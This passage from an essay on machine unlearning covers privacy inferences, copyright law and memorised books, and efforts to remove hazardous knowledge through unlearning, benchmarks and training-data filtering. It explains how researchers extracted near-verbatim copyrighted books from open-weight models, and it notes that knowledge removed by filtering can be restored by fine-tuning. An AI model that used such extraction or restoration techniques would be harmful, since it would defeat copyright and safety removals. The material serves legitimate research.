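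Inferences that combine scattered facts about one person are easier to condemn. Dwork and Roth recall that researchers identified the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts in an "anonymised" collection by matching the collection with the public voter register. Others identified Netflix subscribers by comparing anonymous film ratings with the Internet Movie Database. Simple counts can also reveal a fact about one person. If a database reports how many people in it carry the sickle cell trait and how many people not named X carry it, subtraction reveals whether X does. All of these inferences depend on the person's own record being in the data, so Mary's case gives no reason to tolerate them.

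Guesses can also do harm without any such record, whether or not they are right. Dwork and Roth describe Mr. T, who buys bread regularly for years and then almost stops. An analyst concludes that he has probably developed type 2 diabetes. If this is true, the analyst has learned something private, and if it is false, Mr. T may suffer for an illness he doesn't have.

When a model guesses who has a rare condition, most of the people harmed by its guesses won't have it. Suppose a model flags 80% of people who have multiple sclerosis and 10% of people who don't. At a firm with 10,000 employees, 30 of whom have the disease, it would flag 24 people who have it and 997 who don't.

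| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Has multiple sclerosis | 24 | 6 |
| Does not | 997 | 8,973 |

Only about 2% of the flagged employees are ill. A much better model that flagged 90% of the ill and 1% of the healthy would still be wrong about nearly four in five of the people it flagged. Better models therefore reduce false guesses without eliminating them, and they make the true guesses more intrusive.

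Erasure can't help the 997, because the guesses about them don't come from any false record. A right to correction, which Bogen and colleagues mention as part of Virginia's privacy law, has the same limitation. They suggest a developer could correct a model by replacing the wrong data and retraining, but here every record in the training data may be accurate. It would help if the model refused to guess and the employer deleted any guess it had already saved.

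### Where tolerance stops

Dwork's distinction between a finding and a person's own record still holds, but it divides inferences by whom the underlying data describes. Whether the data is public and who wrote it down matter little.

| Source of the inference | Differential privacy | EU law | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered facts about her, including public ones | Limits it only if everything about her counts as one row | Probably within the right to erasure, subject to the exceptions | Outside the deletion right unless the business collected the facts from her |
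| Patterns in other people's data | Tolerates it | No clear right to have the pattern erased | No clear right unless a company uses the result in a profile |
| A guess about her that a company has saved | Tolerates it if it follows from a finding about other people | Likely to be personal data concerning her | Her personal information if it is part of a profile, though the deletion right may not cover it |

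The claim that privacy tolerates inferences from public or other people's data is about half right. An erasure request doesn't reach what a model learns from other patients, but it does reach the charity page, which is public and written by somebody else but is still about Valk. The purpose-based proposal draws nearly the same line, because its baseline is a model trained without data about her. That baseline would still allow a model to tell an employer that she is probably ill, so a privacy standard also needs a limit on sensitive guesses about named people, which the developer would have to enforce through suppression.

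## Copyright: whether a claim reaches facts, summaries and implications

The novelist who wants a model to forget her detective story seems to need much less than Ines Valk. Under the purpose-based proposal, the developer has to stop the model from reproducing her expression, and inferences hardly matter because working out a plot is not copying it. If so, copyright requires only a test of the model's wording. This claim is strong for factual works but weaker for fiction, because US courts have treated some accounts of a story's events as copying even when they repeat little of its text.

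### Why a history book's facts can stay

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act denies protection to any idea, procedure, system, concept, principle or discovery, however an author has explained it. The Supreme Court had already applied this rule in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), long before the Act. Selden's book explained a method of bookkeeping and included blank forms for it, and Baker sold account books that used much the same method. The Court held that Selden's copyright covered his explanation but that anyone could use the method.

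Copyright does not protect facts, for a similar reason. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a publisher copied a telephone company's listings into its own directory without permission. The Court held that nobody owns a name, a town and a phone number, however much work it took to collect them. A compiler can own an original selection or arrangement of facts, but alphabetical order is not original.

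Suppose a historian discovers, after six years in the archives, that a coal mine flooded in 1911 because its manager had sold the pumps, and her book is the only source for this. She asks a developer to make a model forget the book. Afterwards the model can't reproduce her sentences, but its answers still include the fact that the manager sold the pumps and her theory of why the owners hid it. Copyright gives her no claim over the fact or the theory. In *Hoehling v. Universal City Studios* (1980), a federal appeals court held that copyright did not protect a historian's theory that a crew member had sabotaged the airship Hindenburg, so a film studio could use it.

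The retraining standard would remove more from the model than the historian's copyright covers. A model trained without her book would probably have no information about the pumps, so the standard would require the unlearned model to lose that information too. She may also have a complaint that the developer copied her book for training, but that is separate from any claim about the model's output.

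The model has to forget somewhat more than her exact sentences, because copyright owners also control derivative works, such as translations, sequels and film adaptations. Courts ask whether a suspected copy is "substantially similar" to the original in its expression. A French translation of the history would clearly need her permission, but a test that looks only for matching strings would miss it because the two texts share almost no strings of words. A better test has to catch translations and close paraphrases, and no program can do this reliably, because even judges have no formula for substantial similarity. Bogen and colleagues describe the common legal tests as subjective and note that copying a feature such as a colour scheme may be a problem with one work but not with another.

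A similar output can also be lawful under fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying depending on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user takes and the effect on its market. The usual example is quoting a paragraph of the history to criticise it. If a developer removes the book altogether, the model can no longer quote that paragraph for a critic or for somebody who wants to avoid paying for the book. Bogen and colleagues point out that no existing unlearning method can distinguish these uses, and that courts also struggle to do so.

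### Facts about an invented world

The historian found out about the pumps, but the novelist made up the story in which the ferryman is the murderer. This difference decided *Castle Rock Entertainment v. Carol Publishing Group* (1998), which concerned *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, a book of 643 trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The publisher argued that the book reported facts about the programme. The federal appeals court in New York held that the actors' names were facts, but that what the characters did on screen was expression invented by the writers. It found that the book had taken enough of this expression to infringe, and rejected the fair use defence.

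Ten years later a trial judge in New York was more sympathetic to a reference book. *Warner Bros. Entertainment v. RDR Books* (2008) concerned a fan's A-to-Z guide to the Harry Potter novels. The judge held that the guide was not a derivative work, because it rearranged the material for reference and did not retell the story. The publisher still lost, because many entries took more of J. K. Rowling's language than a reference book needed, particularly from her two short companion books. The judge also said that authors have no general right to stop others from publishing guides to their work. The publisher later brought out a revised version.

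Under either decision, a model almost certainly doesn't infringe by telling a reader who the murderer is, because one invented fact is too little to count as a substantial part of a novel. The trivia book infringed because of how much it took in total, so the logical test, which takes one target fact at a time, is a poor fit for copyright. Stating any one of 643 invented facts can be lawful even if reproducing the whole collection is not, and deleting the supporting facts behind any one of them would achieve nothing. The novelist might reasonably want a limit on how much of her story the model sets out at once, which is a rule about outputs.

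How the model learned the story matters less. Suppose the developer deletes the novel and the model then pieces together a long retelling from reviews and reading-group notes. Copying a work indirectly is still copying, so relying on the reviews doesn't make the retelling an independent work. It does limit how much of the novel the model can retell, because a retelling based on reviews can't include scenes that no reviewer described. A court would compare the retelling with the novel, and the fact that the model inferred it from retained material would neither make it an infringement nor excuse one.

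Characters further complicate a test based on wording, because US courts protect a distinctive character apart from any particular text. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the less developed a character is, the less copyright can protect it. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a federal appeals court in California extended protection to the Batmobile because it had kept distinctive traits through decades of comics, television and film. A user can ask an image generator for a thin boy with round glasses, a wand and a lightning-shaped scar, and get a recognisable Harry Potter without typing his name. A filter that blocks the name won't prevent this, and neither will deleting the novels if the user's description supplies what the model lacks. CommonCanvas, which can draw Mickey Mouse after training on holiday photographs, has the same problem. So for pictures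 of characters, the developer has to care about what a model can reconstruct, but only because the reconstruction may itself be a copy.

### Plot summaries and the case against OpenAI

Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, has ruled on summaries of both journalism and fiction. The first ruling, in April 2025, concerned the Center for Investigative Reporting, a news organisation that objected to summaries of its articles by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Diab (2026) reports in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* that Stein dismissed this claim because the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and arranged the facts differently, for example in a bulleted list.

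In October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss a similar claim by novelists. The exhibits included ChatGPT's summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. Stein said a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar because it used "copyrightable elements" of the novel "such as setting, plot, and characters" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*). He also said it conveyed the feel of the book by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes", and he distinguished the news summaries in a footnote (IPWatchdog, *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs*, 2025). The ruling also covered ChatGPT's outlines for possible sequels (Banner Witcoff, *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss*).

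The same judge thus reached opposite results, six months apart, on two kinds of summary that a test of wording would treat alike, since neither recited its source at length. The obvious difference is that news articles report real events, while Martin invented the events in his novel.

Stein had to decide only whether a jury could find for the authors on the claims in their complaint. He did not find that OpenAI had infringed, and he left fair use for later. Sag, in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, nevertheless calls the opinion a "fundamental assault" on the distinction between ideas and expression, because it suggests that even short summaries of popular fiction probably infringe unless they are fair use. He points to the thousands of Wikipedia articles that contain such summaries. The worry is serious, because little of a plot would be free to use if people had to rely on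 fair use to say what a novel is about. Courts can avoid that result by treating a summary as similar only if it takes a great deal from the original, as the trivia book did with its 643 questions, but Stein did not say how much would be too much.

When Diab wrote in February 2026, no court had decided whether an AI summary that resembles a protected work is fair use. In September 2026, the parties in the combined lawsuits asked Stein to rule without a trial on whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, and on related claims. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. The question was still open in mid-November.

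### How much of a book a model can recite

Disputes over wording are easier to settle by experiment. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training. The researchers picked half at random and chose the rest to include popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, which makes the Llama models.

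Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The method takes a passage of 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50, and calculates the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given everything before it:

p = Pr(t₅₁ | t₁ … t₅₀) × Pr(t₅₂ | t₁ … t₅₁) × … × Pr(t₁₀₀ | t₁ … t₉₉)

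The researchers then move ten characters along and repeat the calculation until they reach the end of the book. They count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would produce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

Cooper and colleagues checked that the threshold does not count lucky guesses as extraction by running the method on four books published after the Llama models' training had ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations counted as extracted. In one of these novels, no other passage had a probability above 10⁻¹³ percent. A passage that passes the threshold was therefore almost certainly in the training data, though not necessarily as part of the book. Phi 4, for example, was not trained by its developer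 on whole copyrighted books, but it could still recite lines from the King James Bible that one of the test books quotes.

For each probability, the table gives the share of two books' text that falls within a continuation at least that probable. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
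| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

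Averages hide how much memorisation varies between books and between models. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Models of similar size also differed on the same book. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B covered 3.9% and Qwen 2.5 72B covered 5.8%. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the 200 books.

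These figures assume that the person asking already has half the text. For a more realistic test, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line of *Harry Potter*, and let it continue from its own output. They used a search for the most probable continuation that gives the same result every time. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a near copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested.

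To handle forget requests, a developer has to measure how much of each book a model can reproduce. A request about *Sandman Slim* would give the developer of these three models almost nothing to remove, at least as text. But the measurement depends on how hard the tester tries to extract the book. With 50-token prompts, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and with 800-token prompts it covered nearly 80%.

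Whether a passage reappears also depends on how the model chooses its words. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of every correct token in a 50-token passage to 80%. If the model picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, it now produces the passage about once in 70,000 attempts, far below the threshold. If it always picks the most likely token, it reproduces the passage exactly on the first attempt. A developer who reports only the random-sampling figure could therefore pass a test of wording with a model that still holds the text.

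According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or fewer than one in 800,000. This is one party's claim in a lawsuit. It doesn't contradict the experiments on books, because Cooper and colleagues measured what someone can get out of a model by trying, while OpenAI's expert counted what had appeared in chats. A copyright standard needs to specify which of these it covers.

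### Whether the parameters contain a copy

If a filter reliably stopped Llama 3.1 70B from reciting *Harry Potter*, whether the copyright owner still had a complaint would depend on whether the model's parameters are themselves a copy of the book. Two European courts disagreed on whether parameters can be a copy of a work, in rulings issued within a week of each other in November 2025.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court found two acts of reproduction, one when the model memorised the lyrics and one when it delivered them to a user. EU copyright law allows people to copy works to analyse them. The court accepted that this exception covered preparing the training data, but held that it did not cover training the model. The case summary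 *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* adds that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. It lists an appeal as pending.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model "does not store" any of the works (quoted in IRIS Merlin, a European bulletin on media law) and that its parameters are purely the product of patterns and features learned in training.

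The two courts disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they decided different questions. The Munich court concluded that the model contained specific lyrics in a form it could reproduce when prompted. Getty did not try to prove the equivalent for its photographs. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) explains that Getty argued the parameters could be an "infringing copy" even if they contained no reproduction of a photograph, as long as making them in the UK would have infringed copyright. Smith rejected this and held that an infringing copy must be a copy. A claimant who proved that a model had memorised a particular photograph would be making a different argument.

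The book measurements suggest that Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter* in a fairly strong sense but does not contain *Sandman Slim*, so the same model can contain some books and not others. Cooper and colleagues conclude that such a model might legally be a derivative work of the books it has memorised, although US courts have so far not been receptive to this argument. They add that there is a good case for fair use when a model memorises text but produces only lawful outputs, and that the case is less straightforward when a company distributes the model itself.

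Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the Munich court stretched the meaning of reproduction by applying it to memorisation that is only a side effect of training. The objection has some force, since OpenAI didn't set out to store lyrics. But copyright infringement doesn't generally depend on intention, and a compressed music file, like a model, contains nothing a person can read or hear until a program decodes it. The comparison is weaker for a passage that a model produces once in a thousand attempts, because a compressed file reproduces the music every time.

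If the parameters are a copy, suppressing the text with a filter is not enough, because the copy remains. The developer would have to change the parameters until the text is unrecoverable, or retrain. Damages could be very large for models that anyone can download. Cooper and colleagues estimate conservatively that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times, and each download could count as distributing a copy of *Harry Potter*. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, and courts can order the destruction of infringing copies.

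If the parameters are not a copy, only outputs matter, and suppression can satisfy the claim. Getty also complained about the images Stable Diffusion produced, and said it dropped this claim because Stability AI agreed to block the prompts in question. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* casts doubt on whether blocking a limited number of prompts was much of a victory.

Even the stricter answer would not always lead to removal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings the parameters into the UK, because the web version runs on servers abroad. If Getty won its appeal, Stability AI could presumably keep offering the web version to British users. Similarly, the Munich order covers storage in Germany, so moving the model to a server abroad might satisfy the order without making the model forget anything.

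Neither answer is final. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. In the same month, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The adviser's opinion does not bind the court, and it concerns the model's outputs.

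The stricter answer would still not require a model to forget facts or plots. The Munich court, quoted in CEPIC's *Groundbreaking Ruling* (2025), distinguished between extracting information from training data and taking the data over completely. Only the second counts as memorisation. A duty to remove a song's lyrics therefore allows the model to retain information about who sang it and what it is about.

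### The attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter

An early experiment in unlearning copyrighted books removed much more than their text. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used about an hour of computing on a single processor to try to make Llama2-7b behave as if it had never trained on the Harry Potter novels. To do this, they estimated in two ways what a model not trained on the novels would have written at each point in the text.

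First they trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it even more inclined to mention Ron and Hermione. A word whose score rose in this copy probably depended on the books, so they subtracted the rise, multiplied by a constant α, from the original score:

generic score = original score − α × max(0, score in the copy − original score)

They set α at 5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model scores "Ron" at 6.0 and "her" at 4.0 as the next word, and the copy scores them at 6.8 and 3.9. The generic score for "Ron" falls to 2.0 and that for "her" stays at 4.0, so "her" becomes the word the model should learn to write.

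This alone did not work well for words the model already predicted with near certainty. The researchers also had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions with ordinary substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the original model on the text with these substitutes, combined its predictions with the first estimate, and trained the model to make the combined predictions on the original text.

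After unlearning, the model's score for familiarity with the Harry Potter books, based on its completions of 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. When asked to name Harry's two best friends, it named a talking cat and a dragon. Its ordinary abilities declined only slightly, with its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, falling from 0.577 to 0.557.

Eldan and Russinovich described their aim as breaking the link between Harry Potter and magic, and their training material included blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries as well as the novels. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) found that the unlearned model denied that the series existed and said that Rowling had not written it. This is an odd result for a copyright remedy, because the series' existence and authorship are facts that no copyright owner could ask a developer to suppress. Eldan and Russinovich had warned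 that the method might remove such material, and assumed that further training could restore it.

The forgetting was also incomplete. The researchers themselves found that the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, though they considered everything that leaked to be Wikipedia-level knowledge that didn't require reading the books. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) showed that questions in Russian easily brought back facts about the characters, and *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also reported that the removal was harder than the original paper had claimed. Under a copyright standard, most of these leaks are not failures. A suitable test would have measured how much of the novels the model could still recite or retell, but the familiarity score mostly measures whether it recognises their world.

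### Whether retraining can prove independent creation

Copyright forbids copying, so if two people write the same thing separately, neither infringes the other's copyright. This defence, called independent creation, gives developers a reason to want a retrained model as evidence. If a novelist complains that a model's story resembles hers, the developer could train another model without her book and give it the same prompt. If the second model writes much the same story, the developer can argue that her book did not cause the resemblance.

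Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect. The developer can delete the novel, but it is very hard to be sure that nothing derived from it remains in the training data. Reviews and reading-group notes may quote it, and fans may have written sequels. Even if these are lawful, they carry some of the novelist's work into the retrained model, so the model did not create the story independently of her.

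The measurements of memorised books make the argument look weaker for long passages of text. A model's chance of reproducing a page it has never seen is practically zero. If a retrained model reproduces a page of the novel anyway, the most likely explanation by far is that the developer missed a copy. Coincidence is much more believable for looser resemblances, since many detective stories have a body in a river and a suspicious heir. But a plot that general is an idea, which copyright doesn't protect, so the developer would seldom need the defence.

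A novelist could make the reverse argument, that her book must have caused the resemblance because a model retrained without it writes something quite different. Bogen and colleagues find this somewhat more convincing but also flawed, because the difference may come from the randomness of training. Training several models with the book and several without it would help, but few novelists could afford that and few courts are likely to order it.

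### Where a test of wording is enough

The claim that copyright concerns expression and not implication holds for the historian, as long as the test of wording covers translation and close paraphrase. The claim must be qualified for the novelist, because some of what happens in her book is also expression. The table compares a text-matching test with the likely position in US law.

| What the model produces | Result of a matching-text test | Likely legal position, leaving fair use aside |
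|---|---|---|
| The mine manager sold the pumps | Passes | Lawful |
| Several pages of the history, nearly word for word | Fails | Infringing |
| A French translation of the history | Passes | Infringing |
| The ferryman is the murderer | Passes | Lawful |
| A detailed retelling of the detective story, chapter by chapter | Passes | Probably infringing |
| A picture of a distinctive character, drawn from a description | Does not apply | Possibly infringing |

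A developer who receives a request about fiction therefore has to check how much of the story the model will retell, and in how much detail, as well as how much text it will recite. This duty is still much lighter than the one Valk's request imposes. The developer can keep every review of the novel and let readers ask the model who did it, because a single inference harms no interest that copyright protects, whereas a single inference from Valk's drug can harm the interest that Valk's request is meant to protect.

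A limit on each answer won't stop a user from collecting the plot one question at a time. Cooper and colleagues argue that someone who runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to obtain an infringing text should bear some responsibility for it. The same seems fair for someone who asks 643 questions about a novel and publishes the answers.

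## Hazardous knowledge: whether the routes to it can be closed

The public health agency that wants a model to forget a nerve agent procedure is closer to Ines Valk's position than to the novelist's, because one inference can defeat the purpose of its request. If the developer removes the published paper but the model can still work out the procedure from general chemistry, the agency has gained little. Removing dangerous knowledge is therefore not enough on its own unless the developer also closes the routes by which the model could derive it. No developer can close every route to a hazard that public sources already explain, but the agency may not need that much.

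### Counting what users and tools supply

Under the logical test, a model fails if the facts it retains imply the target. A test for hazards has to be stricter, because a user can type in a missing fact and a search tool can find one. Let K be the facts the model retains, U the facts the user supplies, S the facts its tools can find, and R the rules of inference. The model passes for a hazardous target h if

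h ∉ Ω(K ∪ U ∪ S, R)

where Ω is the deductive closure, as before.

Adding facts to a set never makes its closure smaller, so if U and S together imply h, the model fails no matter how much the developer deletes from K. Deletion can help only if every route to h needs at least one fact that neither the user nor the tools can provide. If U can include anything, every model fails, since a user could type the whole procedure and ask the model to repeat it. The test therefore needs an assumption about what the user knows, because a model that passes for a teenager with a chemistry set may fail for someone with a doctorate.

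The developer can't just delete more concepts, as Shumailov and colleagues show by adding a zebra to their tiger example. Their imaginary model represents a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. If the developer removes "striped" so that users can't describe a tiger to the model, the model can no longer reason about zebras.

They write the result as

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

where M is the original model, M̂ is the unlearned one, and X̂ stands for inputs about the forbidden subject. This holds for exact unlearning too.

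The argument shows that removal alone cannot pass the stricter test. It is less useful for judging how much danger remains, because someone who can put every missing detail of a laboratory procedure in a prompt already has most of what the agency wanted to keep from them. Removal might stop people who don't know what is missing.

### Why full closure removes too much

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, explain why the parts of a hazard are so hard to isolate. A fact is fairly local, but a capability combines many facts and skills, sometimes from different fields, so a dangerous capability can arise from individually harmless knowledge. They consider it relatively easy to remove the effect of particular training documents and harder to remove general knowledge spread across many documents. The hardest cases are knowledge whose danger depends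 on who uses it and abilities that draw on general reasoning. Valk's newspaper article is near the easy end of this scale and the agency's request is near the hard end, which fits the researchers' view that privacy is the most viable use of unlearning.

They also warn that a model that has lost one way of making a substance might put together another that is harder to detect, but they report no experiment that shows this.

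The school chemistry example from Bogen and colleagues shows what a model would lose if every route to hazardous knowledge were closed. In the Flores family example, the developer could block the inference by deleting a particular fact, such as who Wyatt's father is. But a derivation of a toxic molecule's formula from school chemistry may consist entirely of general rules about how atoms bond, which also apply to medicines, fertilisers and soap. Blocking it would then mean deleting a rule that every chemistry student needs. Even when the targets were specific facts about wizards, a model lost some nearby knowledge under DUMIC's minimum cut.

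Closing these routes can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new settings. A model that has never learned which substances are dangerous might similarly fail to notice that a question is about one. Bogen and colleagues advise policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They note that a tool may be unable to design a bioweapon only because it can do very little at all.

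### A benchmark made of neighbouring knowledge

Publishing real weapon instructions to test whether a model has forgotten them would be irresponsible. Li and colleagues therefore wrote the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP, 2024) about precursor knowledge, which someone would need before the hazardous step, and neighbouring knowledge, which is closely related to it. The benchmark has 1,987 questions on cybersecurity and, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%.

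WMDP tests knowledge that surrounds a hazard, on the assumption that a model without it probably doesn't know the hazard either. The score therefore depends partly on whether the routes to the hazard are closed, and a developer can't lower it by deleting a single dangerous document. But the questions are harmless by design, so a drop that counts as successful forgetting on WMDP is also a loss of harmless knowledge, and would count as lost utility on a biology exam.

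The benchmark also doesn't test derivation. Bogen and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions don't cover open-ended exchanges in which a user supplies information and the model reasons from it. A model could score no better than chance on the 3,668 questions and still explain a procedure to someone who pastes in the missing parts. A high score also doesn't show that a model would help anyone build a weapon. Amazon's framework sets its threshold at instruction that gives a non-expert material help beyond what public tools and research offer. The Nova assessment uses WMDP only to measure recall, and combines automated tests with human studies.

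### Leaving hazardous texts out of training

A developer has less to remove from a model that never trained on hazardous texts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered data for one model and filtered versions for the others.

To build the filter, the researchers used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology. The strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. For the final stage, which uses more specialised data, they also tried a weaker filter that passed the flagged documents to a classifier trained on examples labelled by experts. The strong filter removed all the flagged documents, 9.36% of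 the data in that stage, while the weaker one removed only 4.96%, because the classifier let through almost half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models did poorly on the biology questions in WMDP, while the unfiltered one scored about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. This is good evidence that filtering can remove one subject without harming unrelated ones. It is weaker evidence that the filtered models would still be useful to someone studying virology, which is closely related to what the filter removed.

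When the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. This confirms by experiment what Shumailov and colleagues had argued from examples. It also shows that a model can meet one of the proposed standards and fail another. A model trained without the flagged documents meets the retraining standard for them by definition, but it fails the stricter test once a tool supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that a form of suppression, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, complemented the filter.

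*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering of training data for safety. It notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and proposes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents so that the rest of the text can stay in training.

More precise filtering would remove less useful text, but it could also leave more supporting facts behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. This may be because removing a whole domain also removes the supporting facts. If so, the claim about derivable routes is partly right, because removal works best when it includes related knowledge, but this makes the model less useful to everyone who works with that knowledge.

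### Excluding viruses from biological models

Biology offers a cleaner experiment because databases label each protein with the organism it comes from. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden parts of amino acid sequences. Some developers already withhold viral data from biological models. Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's excluded a large set of viral proteins.

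Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Their widest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which is the nearest equivalent here to deleting supporting facts.

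In one test, the model ranked mutations by how much they change a protein's function. The score is the correlation between this ranking and laboratory measurements. The table shows how much the score rose from the smallest model to the largest, with a filter that removed all viral proteins but not their relatives.

| Training data | Viral proteins | Non-viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | +0.196 | +0.232 |
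| Without viral proteins | +0.071 | +0.231 |

The filtered models got about a third of the improvement on viral proteins and nearly all of it on other proteins. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average viral score by 0.124. On a different test, predicting which parts of a protein touch, the largest filtered model lost 2.80 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.60 on the others. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering because one might expect larger models to work around missing data more easily.

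The loss varied widely between virus families, though. One family accounted for most of it, and on some others the filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one, despite having trained on no viral proteins. For those families, either the viral data had taught the unfiltered model little, or other proteins had taught the filtered model much the same thing. In the second case, the filtered model would have derived the removed knowledge from the remaining data, by rules of inference that nobody could list.

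Filtering is also not permanent in models that anyone can download, because people with suitable data and modest computing resources can restore much of the missing knowledge.

### Separating harmful uses from harmless ones

If a model stored harmful and harmless uses of a subject separately, a developer could remove one and keep the other. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to find such a separation. The method runs about 2,000 harmless technical questions through a model and records the directions in which its internal activations mostly vary. With those directions as the columns of a matrix V, it defines

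P = I − VVᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. P removes from any activation the part that lies along the harmless directions. The developer then trains the model to do worse on hazardous text, but multiplies every change to the parameters, ΔW, by P. For an activation h that lies entirely along the harmless directions, Ph is zero, so ΔWPh is zero too and the change has no effect.

Ronchetti tested this on four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The table gives percentages before and after unlearning. Compliance is the share of 519 hazardous requests that the model answered. Some figures are calculated from the published scores. WMDP-Cyber is the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

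| Model | Compliance | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Qwen refused far more hazardous requests and still answered all the harmless ones, but its cybersecurity knowledge barely changed. SmolLM3, which hardly ever refused before, didn't start refusing. Only Granite lost much of its hazardous knowledge, and it also lost a great deal of general knowledge. Ronchetti accepts that the method mainly steers a model towards refusal and does not erase the underlying facts. For the agency, the Qwen result may be useful suppression, but it isn't evidence that a developer can remove a hazard and leave the closely related science untouched.

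### Whether a model can re-derive what it lost

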